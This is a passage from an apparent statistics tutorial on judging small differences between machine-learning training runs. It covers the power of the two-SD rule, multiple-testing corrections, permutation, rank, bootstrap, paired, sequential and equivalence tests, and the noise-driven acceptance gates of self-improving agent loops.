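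Small differences take many runs to detect reliably. In the simulations by Colas and colleagues, Welch's test found a difference of 1 SD 55% of the time with ten runs per side and 86% with 20. It found a difference of half an SD 9% of the time with five runs per side, 69% with 50 and 94% with 100. If a benchmark score has an SD of 0.9 points, as in the invented baseline, five runs per side can usually detect a gain of about 2 points but will miss most gains of 1 point.

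### Why "not significant" is weak evidence of no effect

Suppose that half of a researcher's ideas do nothing and the other half raise the score by 1 SD. If Welch's test with five runs per side finds no significant difference, the chance that an idea is a real improvement falls only from 50% to 43%. If the means version finds none, it falls to 46%. Such results should barely change what the researcher believes, but in practice they often end work on an idea. If the working ideas instead raised the score by 2 SD, a nonsignificant Welch's test would lower the chance from 50% to about 19%.

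In a 2018 tutorial, Colas and colleagues compared two ways of adding random exploration to the same learning program, with five seeds each. The mean scores were 3,523 and 4,905 and the SDs were 1,341 and 990, a difference of about 1.2 SD. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1, and every unpaired version of the two-SD rule would also have found no difference. They estimated that a one-sided test with five seeds each had a 51% chance of missing a real difference this large, and that ten seeds would reduce the chance to 19%.

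With ten seeds per side, the means were 3,690 and 5,323, and the difference was statistically significant. The tutorial reports a p-value of 0.0037. The printed means and SDs give about 0.011, which is also significant at the 5% level. The five-seed test therefore probably missed a real difference, although one example can't show how common such misses are.

*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) reports a similar reversal. The researchers compared a new training method with several baselines on five seeds and found no significant difference in one noisy environment. With 15 seeds, the new method differed from every baseline with p below 0.002. The researchers then estimated the power of their original test, the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the ranking of the scores. They simulated 4,000 experiments by drawing repeatedly from the five observed seeds, assuming that the baselines' worst-case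 scores were 1.5 times those of the new method. The estimated power was 33% with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with 15.

Those power estimates may be somewhat optimistic. Redrawing the same five scores cannot produce one more extreme than those already seen, so the simulation leaves out unusually bad training runs unless one was among the first five. The redrawn scores also have, on average, only 80% of the estimated variance.

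The same caution applies to claims that two systems are equivalent. With three runs per side, Welch's test detects a 2 SD difference only 37% of the time, so systems reported as "statistically indistinguishable" after a three-seed comparison may still differ by a lot. A confidence interval is more useful. An interval from −0.2 to 0.3 points excludes any difference that most researchers would care about, whereas one from −1 to 3 points leaves the question open.

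### Why gains that pass look too large

When a test has low power, the results that pass it tend to overstate the true effect. With five runs per side, Student's t-test requires an observed gap of at least 2.306 × 0.63 = 1.46 SD if the sample SDs match the true one. A real improvement of 1 SD can therefore pass only when chance increases the gap by at least 0.46 SD or the sample SDs come out too small.

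When a true improvement of 1 SD passes the rule, the average observed gain is about 1.7 SD, which is two thirds too large. A true improvement of half an SD rarely passes, and when it does, the average observed gain is about 1.5 SD, three times the true value. Roughly one in 30 of these passing results has the wrong sign, so a helpful change appears harmful. The problem almost disappears for large effects, and improvements of 2 SD that pass show an average gain of 2.2 SD.

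This exaggeration can make follow-up experiments too small. A researcher who sees a gain of 1.7 SD and plans a confirmation with 80% power would choose seven runs per side. If the true gain is 1 SD, the confirmation needs 17 runs per side, and the one with seven will probably fail even though the improvement is real.

### Where the rule works well

The two-SD rule is easiest to defend when it compares means, with five runs on both sides and similar noise. It needs no statistical table, and its false alarm rate is 3.4%, lower than a standard 5% test. It finds 56% of improvements of 2 SD and almost 90% of improvements of 3 SD. It is a cautious filter for a researcher who is looking for large gains and can accept missing small ones.

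The rule works better if the researcher pools the SDs of the baseline and the variant instead of using only the baseline's. The false alarm rate drops from 3.4% to 1.3%, while the chance of detecting a 2 SD improvement falls only from 56% to about 53%. The droplet-shape study used this pooled form, but with three training runs per side, which raises the false alarm rate to 7.0%.

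## Trying many prompts or settings against one threshold

The error rates in the previous section apply to a single comparison, but researchers usually make several. Someone tuning a prompt might write twenty versions, run each once and compare them all with the same five baseline runs. If none of the versions changes anything, the single-run rule's 14.2% false alarm rate leads to an average of 2.8 false alarms, about half of which look like gains.

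The false alarms tend to occur together because the comparisons share a baseline. If the five baseline runs happen to have similar scores, the band is too narrow and many prompts fall outside it at once. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore about 70%, compared with 95% for twenty independent comparisons. The chance of at least one false gain is about 50%.

Knowing the true mean and SD would not solve the problem, because the researcher looks at the highest of twenty scores. When none of the twenty prompts has any effect, the highest score is on average 1.87 SD above the true mean, and it is more than 2 SD above it 37% of the time. For the invented baseline, with a mean of 71.8 and an SD of 0.89, the highest score would average about 73.5. With five prompts, the highest score averages 1.16 SD above the mean, rising to 1.54 SD with ten and 2.51 SD with 100.

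Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it also affects prompts that really do differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses the standard result that, when effects and noise are normally distributed, the real share of the winner's measured advantage equals the variance of the true effects divided by the total variance. Suppose the true effects of twenty prompts have an SD half as large as the noise SD. The real share is then 0.25/1.25, or 20%. The winner would appear 2.1 noise SDs better than the average prompt but would really be only 0.4 noise SDs better.

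### Corrections for many tests

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false alarm in a set of tests. For twenty independent tests at the 5% level, it is 64%. The expected number of false alarms is the number of tests times the level, so the 60 tests in an example from *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) would produce three on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. The chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5% even if the tests share a baseline. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on a training method, reports 21 tests and uses a threshold of 0.05/21, or about 0.0024. All 21 results passed, with p below 0.0001.

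Five runs per side rarely produce p-values small enough to pass a Bonferroni correction. With twenty prompts, a t-test at the corrected level requires an observed gap of 2.7 SD, up from 1.46 SD for a single comparison. The test's power to detect a true difference of 2 SD falls from 79% to about 24%. With one run per prompt, the required gap is 7.4 SD.

The Holm correction recovers some power while keeping the same limit on false alarms. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. *AgentAssay* (2026), on testing software agents, applies the correction to sets of test scenarios.

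The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those that pass. It compares the smallest p-value with 1/20 of 5%, the next with 2/20 of 5%, and so on, then accepts every result up to the last one that meets its threshold. If no prompt works, every accepted result is false, and the procedure limits the chance of accepting any to 5%. If some prompts work, it allows a few false results among those it accepts.

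These are the thresholds for five invented p-values.

| Prompt | p-value | Uncorrected | Benjamini-Hochberg | Holm | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.012 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.0125 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.021 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.0167 | 0.010 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.0250 | 0.010 |
| E | 0.600 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.0500 | 0.010 |
| Prompts accepted | | A, B, C, D | A, B, C | A, B | A |

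Comparing the prompts with each other as well as with the baseline requires a stronger correction, since twenty prompts form 190 pairs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations of eleven strategies for handling p-values from 3 to 20 groups. For confidence intervals that must all hold at once, it recommends the Šidák correction when there are fewer than 100 data points. For twenty tests, that correction sets the significance level for each test at 0.00256, almost the same as Bonferroni's 0.0025.

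These guarantees hold only if the researcher chooses the set of tests before seeing the data. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) examines AI agents that analyze data and sometimes correct their own p-values. The agents correct only for the tests they ran, and the number of those tests depends on the data, so the correction is not valid in general. The agents also applied corrections inconsistently in 100 simulations where every significant finding was false.

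A robotics team avoided this problem by writing its plan before the experiment began. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), robot agents edit their own instructions overnight. The main test compares the edited agent with the unchanged one on tasks reserved for the comparison, using 48 new seeds per task, and requires p below 0.01. The team added up the error rates of all its planned tests to cap the chance of any false alarm at 10.2%.

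### Confirming the winner with new runs

A simpler remedy is to run the winning prompt again with new seeds. The new scores did not influence the choice, so they are free of the winner's curse, and a single comparison needs no correction. The baseline should have new runs too, because reusing an unlucky set of five would make the winner look too good a second time. The original winning run also has to be left out of the new average. If it stays in as one of five, a prompt that is no better than the baseline still gets an average advantage of 0.37 SD.

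Suppose one of twenty prompts improves the score by 2 SD and the others do nothing. With one run each, the good prompt has the highest score 56% of the time. When it does, comparing five new runs of it with five of the baseline detects the improvement 79% of the time, so the whole procedure takes 30 runs and succeeds 44% of the time. Running all twenty prompts and the baseline five times each takes 105 runs, and a Bonferroni test then finds the good prompt 24% of the time, or about 52% if the researcher pools the SD across all 21 groups. Retesting the top two or three prompts, instead of only the winner, would recover some of the cases where a useless prompt came first.

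### When the winner becomes the next baseline

Automated research loops repeat this selection many times. The best-known is Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small public program in which an AI agent edits the code that trains a language model. After each change, the agent trains the model for five minutes, measures its error on a validation set in bits per byte, and keeps the change only if the error fell. The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight. According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy designed it for a single agent improving the code along one path, so each change the agent keeps becomes the starting point for the next.

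This rule has no noise threshold. If the score of the current best program, the champion, comes from one ordinary run, a change that does nothing beats it half the time. But each lucky win improves the champion's recorded score, which makes the next win less likely. If all 100 changes in a night did nothing, the agent would still keep about four on average, and the final recorded score would be about 2.5 SD better than the program's true mean.

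*AutoScientists*, in which teams of agents work on the same training task, calls the damage from such mistakes "champion pollution". Its system accepts gains above 2 SD immediately. It reruns smaller gains with a second seed and accepts them only if both runs beat the champion.

Since 2 SD is about 1.4 SE of the gap between two single runs, a change with no effect clears the threshold about 8% of the time. The second seed is a weaker check than it appears, because both runs are compared with the same champion score. If that score comes from one ordinary run, all orderings of the three scores are equally likely, so both new runs beat the champion a third of the time. Including the cases where the first run clears 2 SD and needs no second run, the system accepts about 34% of changes that do nothing.

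That figure depends heavily on the champion's luck. The table assumes that the noise SD is known.

| Champion's recorded score | No-effect changes accepted by autoresearch | No-effect changes accepted by AutoScientists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 SD worse than its true mean | 84% | 73% |
| Equal to its true mean | 50% | 26% |
| 1 SD better | 16% | 2.6% |
| 2 SD better | 2.3% | under 0.1% |
| One ordinary run, averaged over its luck | 50% | 34% |

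For a real gain of 1 SD, the chance of acceptance is one row further up in the table. Against a champion whose score is 2 SD too good, autoresearch would accept that gain 16% of the time and AutoScientists 2.6%. So a champion with a lucky score blocks most small real improvements as well as most false ones.

AutoScientists estimates noise from the changes it runs with a second seed, rather than from dedicated runs. It uses a conservative default SD until it has three pairs of scores, then calculates the SD from the differences within pairs, and fixes that value after five pairs for the rest of the search. An SD from three pairs has only 3 degrees of freedom, which raises the 8% false alarm rate to 13%. With five pairs the rate is 11%.

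The pairs are also not a random sample, because a change gets a second seed only if its first run beat the champion by a small margin. This hardly affects the calculated SD if the champion's score is not unusually lucky. But if that score is 2 SD too good, a change that does nothing needs a very lucky first run to get a second seed. The SD calculated from pairs of such changes would then be almost twice the true one, which makes the 2 SD threshold even stricter.

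Both systems started from a champion that scored 0.9777 after 50 earlier experiments. AutoScientists accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments and lowered the score to 0.9730, while autoresearch accepted none in 100. The seed SD was about 0.0007, so the total gain is nearly 7 SD, far more than luck alone would produce. The individual steps are less certain, because at most three of the seven can have exceeded 2 SD. The others presumably relied on the second seed. One of the seven was a "noise-floor recalibration of the starting champion", which sounds more like a new measurement than a better program.

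Autoresearch's failure is also hard to interpret. If its 100 changes had no effect and the champion's score came from an ordinary run, the chance that none would succeed would be only 1%. Most of the changes may have been harmful, or the champion's score may have been lucky after 50 rounds of selection. Rerunning the champion a few times would help separate these explanations. The researchers note that the search used the same validation data throughout, so the final scores are not an independent test.

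### Lenient gates and held-out tests

Other 2026 papers on self-improving systems report how often a useless change gets through. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) let an AI agent controlling a simulated robot arm rewrite its own instructions. A rewrite replaces the current version if it succeeds in at least three more of 72 validation attempts and is no less safe. They estimate that a rewrite with no effect meets the three-success margin about 28% of the time.

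They had measured the noise by running the starting instructions three times on 51 tasks. The runs had 30, 30 and 31 successes, but 20 of the tasks changed outcome between runs. That implies an SD of about 4.3 for the difference in successes over 72 attempts, so the margin of three is 0.7 SD. A 2 SD threshold would require a margin of nine.

*ScienceClaw* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter gate for an agent that solves scientific tasks and updates its own tools. Each candidate update is scored once on each of two validation tasks. Suppose an update has no effect, and chance alone makes each task come out better with probability p and worse with the same probability. A rule that accepts any net improvement passes the update if both tasks improve (probability p²) or if one improves and the other stays the same (probability 2p(1 − 2p)), for a total of 2p − 3p². The paper's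 "noise guard" requires both tasks to improve, which lowers the probability to p².

With p = 0.1, the guard reduces false acceptances from 17% to 1%. It also reduces power. An update that helps each task half the time and harms it 10% of the time passes 25% of the time, down from 65%. The formula assumes that noise is independent across comparisons, but the system compares each candidate with stored results for the current version. If the current version usually solves 80% of such tasks but happened to fail both, an update that does nothing has a 64% chance of passing.

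*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026), which improves an agent's answers to questions about long chat histories, has the most lenient of these gates. In the last step, an update that has passed earlier checks only has to do no worse on a separate set of questions, so a useless update passes this step more than half the time. The step still caught severe overfitting. In one search, a gain of 18 points on the questions used for tuning shrank to 4 points on the separate set. Final gains were 5 to 10 points in four of five repetitions and 1 point in the fifth, where the loop had accepted changes within the noise. Nakajima proposes a stricter threshold.

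Yang and Xu defend their margin by arguing that it only decides which instructions the system keeps working with. They base their claims of improvement on 99 attempts at types of task that the system never used for tuning. On one such set, the instructions from five searches succeeded in 18 to 42 more attempts than the starting version. In *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that, in automated research in general, an agent may follow any signal that helps it explore, but a discovery should count only on evidence that the search could not adapt to.

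Hu and Tang provide the most direct evidence on whether stricter acceptance rules lead to better final results. In their experiments, language models rewrote their own instructions for classification and math tasks and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small, fixed set of questions. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were real improvements. The final score on the fixed set exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Yet none of the stricter rules they tried, including significance tests and confirmation on a second half of the questions, reliably produced better final instructions than keeping whatever scored higher. This may be because an instruction with a lucky score is harder to beat and so already acts as a threshold, as happens in autoresearch.

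Their theory also shows that no fixed multiple of the SD is right for every search. For a single decision with independent noise, the best threshold is the average harm of a proposal times the noise variance, divided by the variance of the true effects. If proposals neither help nor harm on average, the best threshold is zero. If proposals lower the score by 1 point on average, their true effects have an SD of 1 point, and the noise in the measured gains has an SD of 2 points, the best threshold is 4 points, or 2 noise SDs.

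A strict rule for accepting changes can also remain valid when a search reuses the same test questions. The method in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tells the agent only whether each change passed, never its score, and divides the permitted error among all possible sequences of decisions. In searches of 200 rounds on a classification task, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were false improvements, compared with none under this method. Its final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

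Five runs are too few to provide that guarantee. With eight candidates per round and a 5% overall error rate, the error rate allowed for one comparison in round 20, after two earlier acceptances, is about one in nine billion. To meet that threshold, a t-test on five runs per side would need a gap of roughly 40 standard errors. Sun and colleagues could meet such strict thresholds because they compared systems on 2,000 or 10,000 separate examples.

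Held-out data has limits too. Yang and Xu designed the third version of their procedure after seeing one result from the final test set, so they consider six later searches, run with the procedure frozen, to be the cleanest evidence. Four of those produced large gains and two kept the starting instructions. The team had also let the system rewrite its own method for improving itself, and one new method beat the original by 29 successes out of 144. But the original had scored 117 in an earlier trial and only 83 in this one, so bad luck in the baseline run may explain part of the gain. In three further searches with each method, the new method did better on average, with p-values of 0.15 and 0.10 on the two held-out sets.

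## Tests that could replace the rule, and how they do in simulation

The corrections in the previous section all require a p-value, which the two-SD rule does not produce. Welch's t-test produces one but assumes roughly normal scores. Other tests avoid that assumption, use the runs more efficiently or are meant for a different question, but most of them need more than five runs.

### Reshuffling the scores

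If a variant changes nothing, the labels "baseline" and "variant" are arbitrary, and every split of the ten scores into two groups of five was equally likely. To run a permutation test, the researcher lists all 252 ways of choosing five of the ten scores and calculates the gap between the group means for each. The p-value is the share of choices whose gap, in either direction, is at least as large as the observed one.

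In the invented example, the variant's five scores add up to 367.0. Only two other sets of five scores reach that total: the five highest, which add up to 367.4, and the variant's scores with its 73.0 exchanged for the baseline's 73.0. Swapping the two groups in each of these three splits gives an equally large gap in the opposite direction. So 6 of the 252 splits are at least as extreme as the real one, and p is 0.024, compared with 0.014 from Welch's test.

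The test doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed, and it doesn't require an estimate of the SD. Its false alarm rate stays at or below the chosen level as long as both sides have the same distribution of scores. This condition is stronger than equal means, and it doesn't hold if the variant makes scores more variable.

With few runs, there are few ways to split them into two groups, which limits how small the p-value can be. The table also covers paired runs, where the researcher can only flip the sign of each seed's difference.

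| Design | Possible arrangements | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Three runs against three | 20 | 0.10 |
| Four against four | 70 | 0.029 |
| Five against five | 252 | 0.008 |
| Three pairs | 8 | 0.25 |
| Five pairs | 32 | 0.0625 |
| Six pairs | 64 | 0.031 |

With three runs per side, a permutation test can never give a significant result at the 5% level, however large the gap. With five per side it can, but not after a Bonferroni correction for more than six comparisons. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) found the same coarseness in p-values computed on real answers from ten language models. With only five rewordings of a prompt, the permutation test gave somewhat fewer false alarms than its nominal 5%. A sign test, which only counts how often each side wins, gave too many false alarms in every setup.

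### Ranks instead of scores

The Mann-Whitney test replaces the ten scores with their ranks from 1 to 10 and adds up the ranks on each side. For the invented scores, it also gives a p-value of 0.024. Because few rank totals are possible, a nominal 5% test with five runs per side has an actual false alarm rate of 3.2%, which reduces its power. The ranked t-test applies Student's formula to the ranks, and its false alarm rate is too high, at 5.6% with five runs per side and 10% with three.

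Researchers often choose rank tests because their scores are not normally distributed. Urbano (2026) argues in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* that this can make the comparison less reliable. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the paired counterpart of the Mann-Whitney test, assumes that the differences are symmetric around their center. Urbano reviewed 25 statistics textbooks and found that 18 described such methods as free of assumptions. In simulations of search-engine evaluations, skewed differences gave the Wilcoxon test too many false alarms, while the t-test remained reliable. Two earlier simulation studies in the same field had recommended the Wilcoxon test. With five paired runs the dispute hardly matters, because the Wilcoxon test, like the sign-flip test, cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625.

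### Pairing runs by seed

When the baseline and variant share seeds, the researcher can test the five per-seed differences instead of the ten scores. If both sides have an SD of σ and the two scores from each seed have a correlation of ρ, each difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, the SE of the mean difference is about a third of what it would be with independent seeds, a reduction that would otherwise take ten times as many runs.

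If the correlation is 0, pairing leaves the SE unchanged but weakens the test. With five seeds per model, the paired test has 4 degrees of freedom instead of 8, so Student's multiplier rises from 2.31 to 2.78. Pairing therefore lowers the gap that a t-test requires only if the correlation is above about 0.31. A negative correlation makes the paired SE larger than the unpaired SE.

If the runs with the invented scores share seeds in the order listed, the correlation is −0.82 and the paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.076. If they share seeds in order of score, the correlation is 0.97 and the p-value is 0.0002. Runs must be paired only by seed, because sorting two columns of numbers can produce a high correlation.

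Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 over 22 shared seeds in a simulated economy where learning programs set taxes with and without a basic income. For the effect on wealth inequality, the paired interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027, while ignoring the pairing gave −0.097 to 0.018. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few stable tax policies the programs settle on. Language models may not show a similar correlation. If a variant changes the size of a model, the same seed produces different initial weights, and the two runs may share only the order of the data.

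Sharma also writes that pairing loses no efficiency when the correlation is zero. That is nearly true with 22 seeds, but not with five.

A sign-flip test compares paired runs without assuming a normal distribution. If the variant has no effect and the differences are symmetric around zero, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The researcher therefore calculates the mean for every pattern of signs, and the p-value is the share of those means at least as far from zero as the observed one. In the invented pairing by order of score, all five differences are positive and nearly equal, and the p-value is 0.0625, the lowest possible with five pairs. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs, and with exactly six, all the differences must have the same sign.

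Some recent papers take account of this floor. *Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration* (2026) compares two ways of carrying over a language model's memory on five seeds. It reports a p-value of 0.475 from the paired t-test and 0.75 from a test over all 32 sign patterns, and claims no winner. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) uses three seeds and notes that its sign test cannot give a p-value below 0.25. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses up to 32 training seeds per comparison. With 32 seeds there are more than four billion sign patterns, but a shortcut can count them exactly because scores on 200 questions can take only a fixed set of values.

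### The bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed one. In the invented example, the researcher draws five scores from the baseline's five, with repeats allowed, does the same for the variant, and records the gap between the two means. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded gaps forms a 95% confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the researcher declares a difference.

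With five runs, this bootstrap interval is too narrow. Redrawn scores have reduced variance, which makes the SE about 11% too small, and the method has no equivalent of Student's larger multiplier to account for uncertainty in the SD. For the invented scores, the bootstrap gives roughly 0.7 to 2.5 points, about a quarter narrower than Welch's interval of 0.43 to 2.77. Its false alarm rate is about 12% for normal scores with five runs per side.

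A refinement of the bootstrap called BCa adjusts the interval for bias and skew. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) tested it on 1,000 simulated datasets of moderately skewed scores. BCa intervals contained the true value almost as often as they should, while ordinary bootstrap intervals missed it too often. BCa still redraws only the observed scores, which is a serious limit when there are just three or five.

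*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes running the baseline and variant on the same three seeds and declaring an improvement only if the BCa interval lies above zero and a sign-flip test gives p below 0.05. In trials on image and news classifiers, the interval lay above zero for five of six real changes, but the sign-flip p-value was never below 0.24. No improvement, however large, can pass this protocol with three seeds or with five, although Du presents it as a cautious guardrail.

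The interval half of the protocol has the opposite fault. If all three differences have the same sign, every resampled mean has that sign too, so the interval must exclude zero. This happens by chance a quarter of the time. Du's check for false alarms could not detect the problem because it compared identical programs on identical seeds, so every difference was exactly zero.

Bootstrapping works better when there are many questions to resample. In July 2026, the job-search company Indeed published a simulation of a model with a true accuracy of 70% that answers each of 200 questions several times. Its engineers ran 2,000 trials and counted how often each of five kinds of 95% interval contained the true accuracy.

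| What each resample contains | Answers per question | Coverage | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with their only answer | 1 | 96.0% | 12.7 points |
| Questions with all their answers | 5 | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Questions, with their answers redrawn as well | 5 | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Questions with one of their answers | 5 | 100% | 12.7 points |
| Questions with their most common answer | 5 | 0% | 8.9 points |

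Redrawing questions while keeping all of each question's answers together gave the narrowest interval and the right coverage. Redrawing the answers as well counts their variation roughly twice. Taking the most common answer to each question measures a different quantity, because a majority of several answers is right more often than a single answer.

Repeated answers narrow the interval less when the model is more consistent. If ρ is the correlation between correctness on repeated answers to one question, k answers per question multiply the interval's width by √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k). In the simulation ρ was only 0.025, so five answers about halved the width. The engineers estimated values of ρ from about 0 to 0.9 on a real benchmark. At 0.5, five answers narrow the interval by only 23%.

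D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, reach a similar view for agents that operate apps. They found that intervals computed by treating each task as an independent coin flip can miss the true value more than half the time. Their method resamples the tasks and then the attempts at each task. Indeed's results suggest this may make the intervals a little too wide.

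Resampling questions can also fail when there are few of them. If a model answers every question correctly, every resample scores 100% and the interval has zero width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling, which gave acceptable coverage at every sample size and accuracy in its simulations. There is no equally simple fix for five training runs, because nobody knows what score to give an imaginary bad run.

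### Borrowing the SD from other experiments

The pooled SD of several configurations is the square root of the weighted average of their sample variances, where each variance is weighted by its degrees of freedom (the configuration's number of runs minus one). Twenty-one configurations with five runs each give 84 degrees of freedom in total, which makes Student's multiplier almost the same as the normal curve's.

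Knowing the SD more precisely helps most when runs are scarcest. With five baseline runs and one variant run, a perfectly known SD would lower the gap required for 5% false alarms from 3.04 to 2.15 SD and raise the power for a 2 SD difference from 29% to 45%. With five runs on each side, power would rise only from 79% to 88% for a 2 SD difference and from 28% to 35% for a 1 SD difference. The remaining uncertainty is in the means, and only more runs can reduce it.

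A 5% test that assumes equal noise across models gives false alarms about a third of the time if the baseline and variant both have twice the pooled SD.

### Adding runs in stages

A researcher whose result is almost significant may run five more seeds and test again. With an ordinary 5% test, this raises the false alarm rate to about 11% after three looks at the data and 14% after five. Staged tests allow repeated looks by making the test at each look stricter.

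*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) does this with permutation tests for programs that learn by trial and error. Each program gets training runs in stages of, say, five, up to a fixed maximum, and the test reshuffles scores only within each stage. *A studentized permutation test in group sequential designs* (2024) uses the same kind of reshuffling. With six planned stages of five runs, AdaStop can stop after the first stage only if every run of one program beat every run of the other. The invented scores would not meet that condition.

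To measure how many runs AdaStop saves, the team drew scores from stored runs of two robot-control programs. With at most five stages of four runs, AdaStop detected the difference between the programs 82% of the time and used about 12 runs per program on average. Fixed-size tests, including Welch's, needed 15 runs per program to detect it 80% of the time.

*ProbeAudit* (Guo, 2026), a tool that checks whether automated research systems have enough evidence for the experiments they choose, uses a t-test for paired seeds instead. With a single comparison, the first look at the results uses half of the 5% error rate, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on. These shares never add up to more than 1, so the researcher does not need to fix a maximum number of looks in advance. The table shows the resulting thresholds for looks after every five seeds, in SDs of the paired differences.

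| Seeds so far | Error rate for this look | Required mean difference | Required in a single planned test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 1.56 SD | 1.24 SD |
| 10 | 0.83% | 1.06 SD | 0.72 SD |
| 15 | 0.42% | 0.88 SD | 0.55 SD |

If the two models' invented runs share seeds in order of score, with the best run of one matched to the best run of the other and so on down, the mean difference is 5.7 SD of the paired differences and passes at the first look. If the runs share seeds in the order listed, it is 1.06 SD, so the researcher would need more seeds.

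Guo tested the method on small classifiers, using stored results from 167,328 training runs. The thresholds were much stricter because many comparisons had to hold at once. With eight seeds per experiment, the method could confirm the best experiment, within a 10% tolerance, in 19.8% of cases. With a budget averaging 32 seeds, it did so in 48.1% of cases when the extra seeds went to the closest rivals and in 38.1% when they were divided evenly. None of the confirmed choices were wrong on separate reference runs.

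The method assumes that the paired differences are normally distributed and that conditions stay the same. When Guo shifted the simulated measurements after the first runs, all the bounds held in 56% of simulated worlds, down from 100%. With a larger shift, they all held in only 7.5%. A version without the normal assumption needs at least seven seeds to give a finite bound on a single comparison.

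### Testing whether two systems are equivalent

Showing that a cheaper method is as good as an expensive one requires an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance on a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and claims equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within it. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure runs two one-sided 5% tests, one for each end of the margin.

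Five runs per system can support only wide equivalence margins. If two systems have identical five-run means and each has a sample SD of 0.9 points, the 90% interval for the difference in means still extends about 1.1 points either side of zero.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, re-examined Knopov's earlier comparison of two ways to train an image model. With two training runs per method, the scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 did not show the methods were equivalent. In simulations with the same amount of noise, two runs per method showed equivalence only about 3% of the time. Even if the methods were exactly equal, an 80% chance of showing equivalence required 12 runs per method.

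### How the tests compare

In 2019, Colas and colleagues simulated six tests on three shapes of score distribution. The earlier power figures for the two t-tests come from these simulations. The table shows how often each test detected a true difference of 2 SD with five runs per side, when both sides had the same shape and spread. The last column gives the calculated false alarm rate for normal scores.

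| Test | Normal scores | Two-peaked scores | Skewed scores | False alarms, normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t-test | 79% | 79% | 84% | 5% |
| Welch's t-test | 77% | 78% | 81% | under 5% |
| Mann-Whitney | 68% | 62% | 74% | 3.2% |
| Ranked t-test | 78% | 74% | 80% | 5.6% |
| Bootstrap | 91% | 91% | 92% | about 12% |
| Permutation test | 79% | 76% | 84% | 4.8% |

The bootstrap leads only because it reports differences so readily. In their 2018 tutorial, Colas and colleagues checked this by repeatedly splitting 42 real training runs of a single program into two random groups. With five runs per group, the bootstrap wrongly found a difference about 10% of the time and Welch's test slightly more than 5%. They advised against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, and in 2019 raised that minimum to 50.

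Their 2019 advice against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs is less convincing. Their test detected 59% of 2 SD differences with three runs per side, but a correct permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.10 with that few runs. Their program probably left out the original grouping when it counted equally extreme splits. Mathieu and colleagues warn that the test's false alarm guarantee depends on including it.

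Rank tests did better than t-tests when both sides were skewed in the same way. With 20 runs per side, Mann-Whitney detected a difference of half an SD 63% of the time, compared with 40% for Welch's test. But when only one side was skewed, Mann-Whitney's false alarm rate was high and rose with more runs. When both sides had two peaks and one had twice the SD of the other, the rate stayed above 10% at every sample size. The t-tests were more robust, though their false alarm rate also reached about 10% when one side was skewed. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend Welch's test with a stricter threshold, such as 0.01.

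Choosing a different test doesn't remove an error that repeats in every run, such as the bias of a language model that marks other models' answers and can consistently favor one side. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* adapts nine standard tests to this problem by estimating the bias from a set of human-marked answers. The adapted tests had false alarm rates close to the target on both simulated and real marks.

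### When a run occasionally collapses

The two-peaked scores in the 2019 simulations were evenly divided between the peaks, so none lay far from the mean, but a training run that fails completely can produce a score that does. Suppose the fifth variant run in the invented example had scored 40.0 instead of 73.6. The variant's mean would fall to 66.7, and it would count as clearly worse under the means version of the two-SD rule, since the gap of 5.1 points exceeds the threshold of 1.79. Welch's test gives a p-value of 0.49, because the failed run raises the variant's SD to 14.9. The permutation test gives 0.99 and Mann-Whitney 0.25. None of the three tests detects a difference, although the other four variant runs all beat the baseline's mean.

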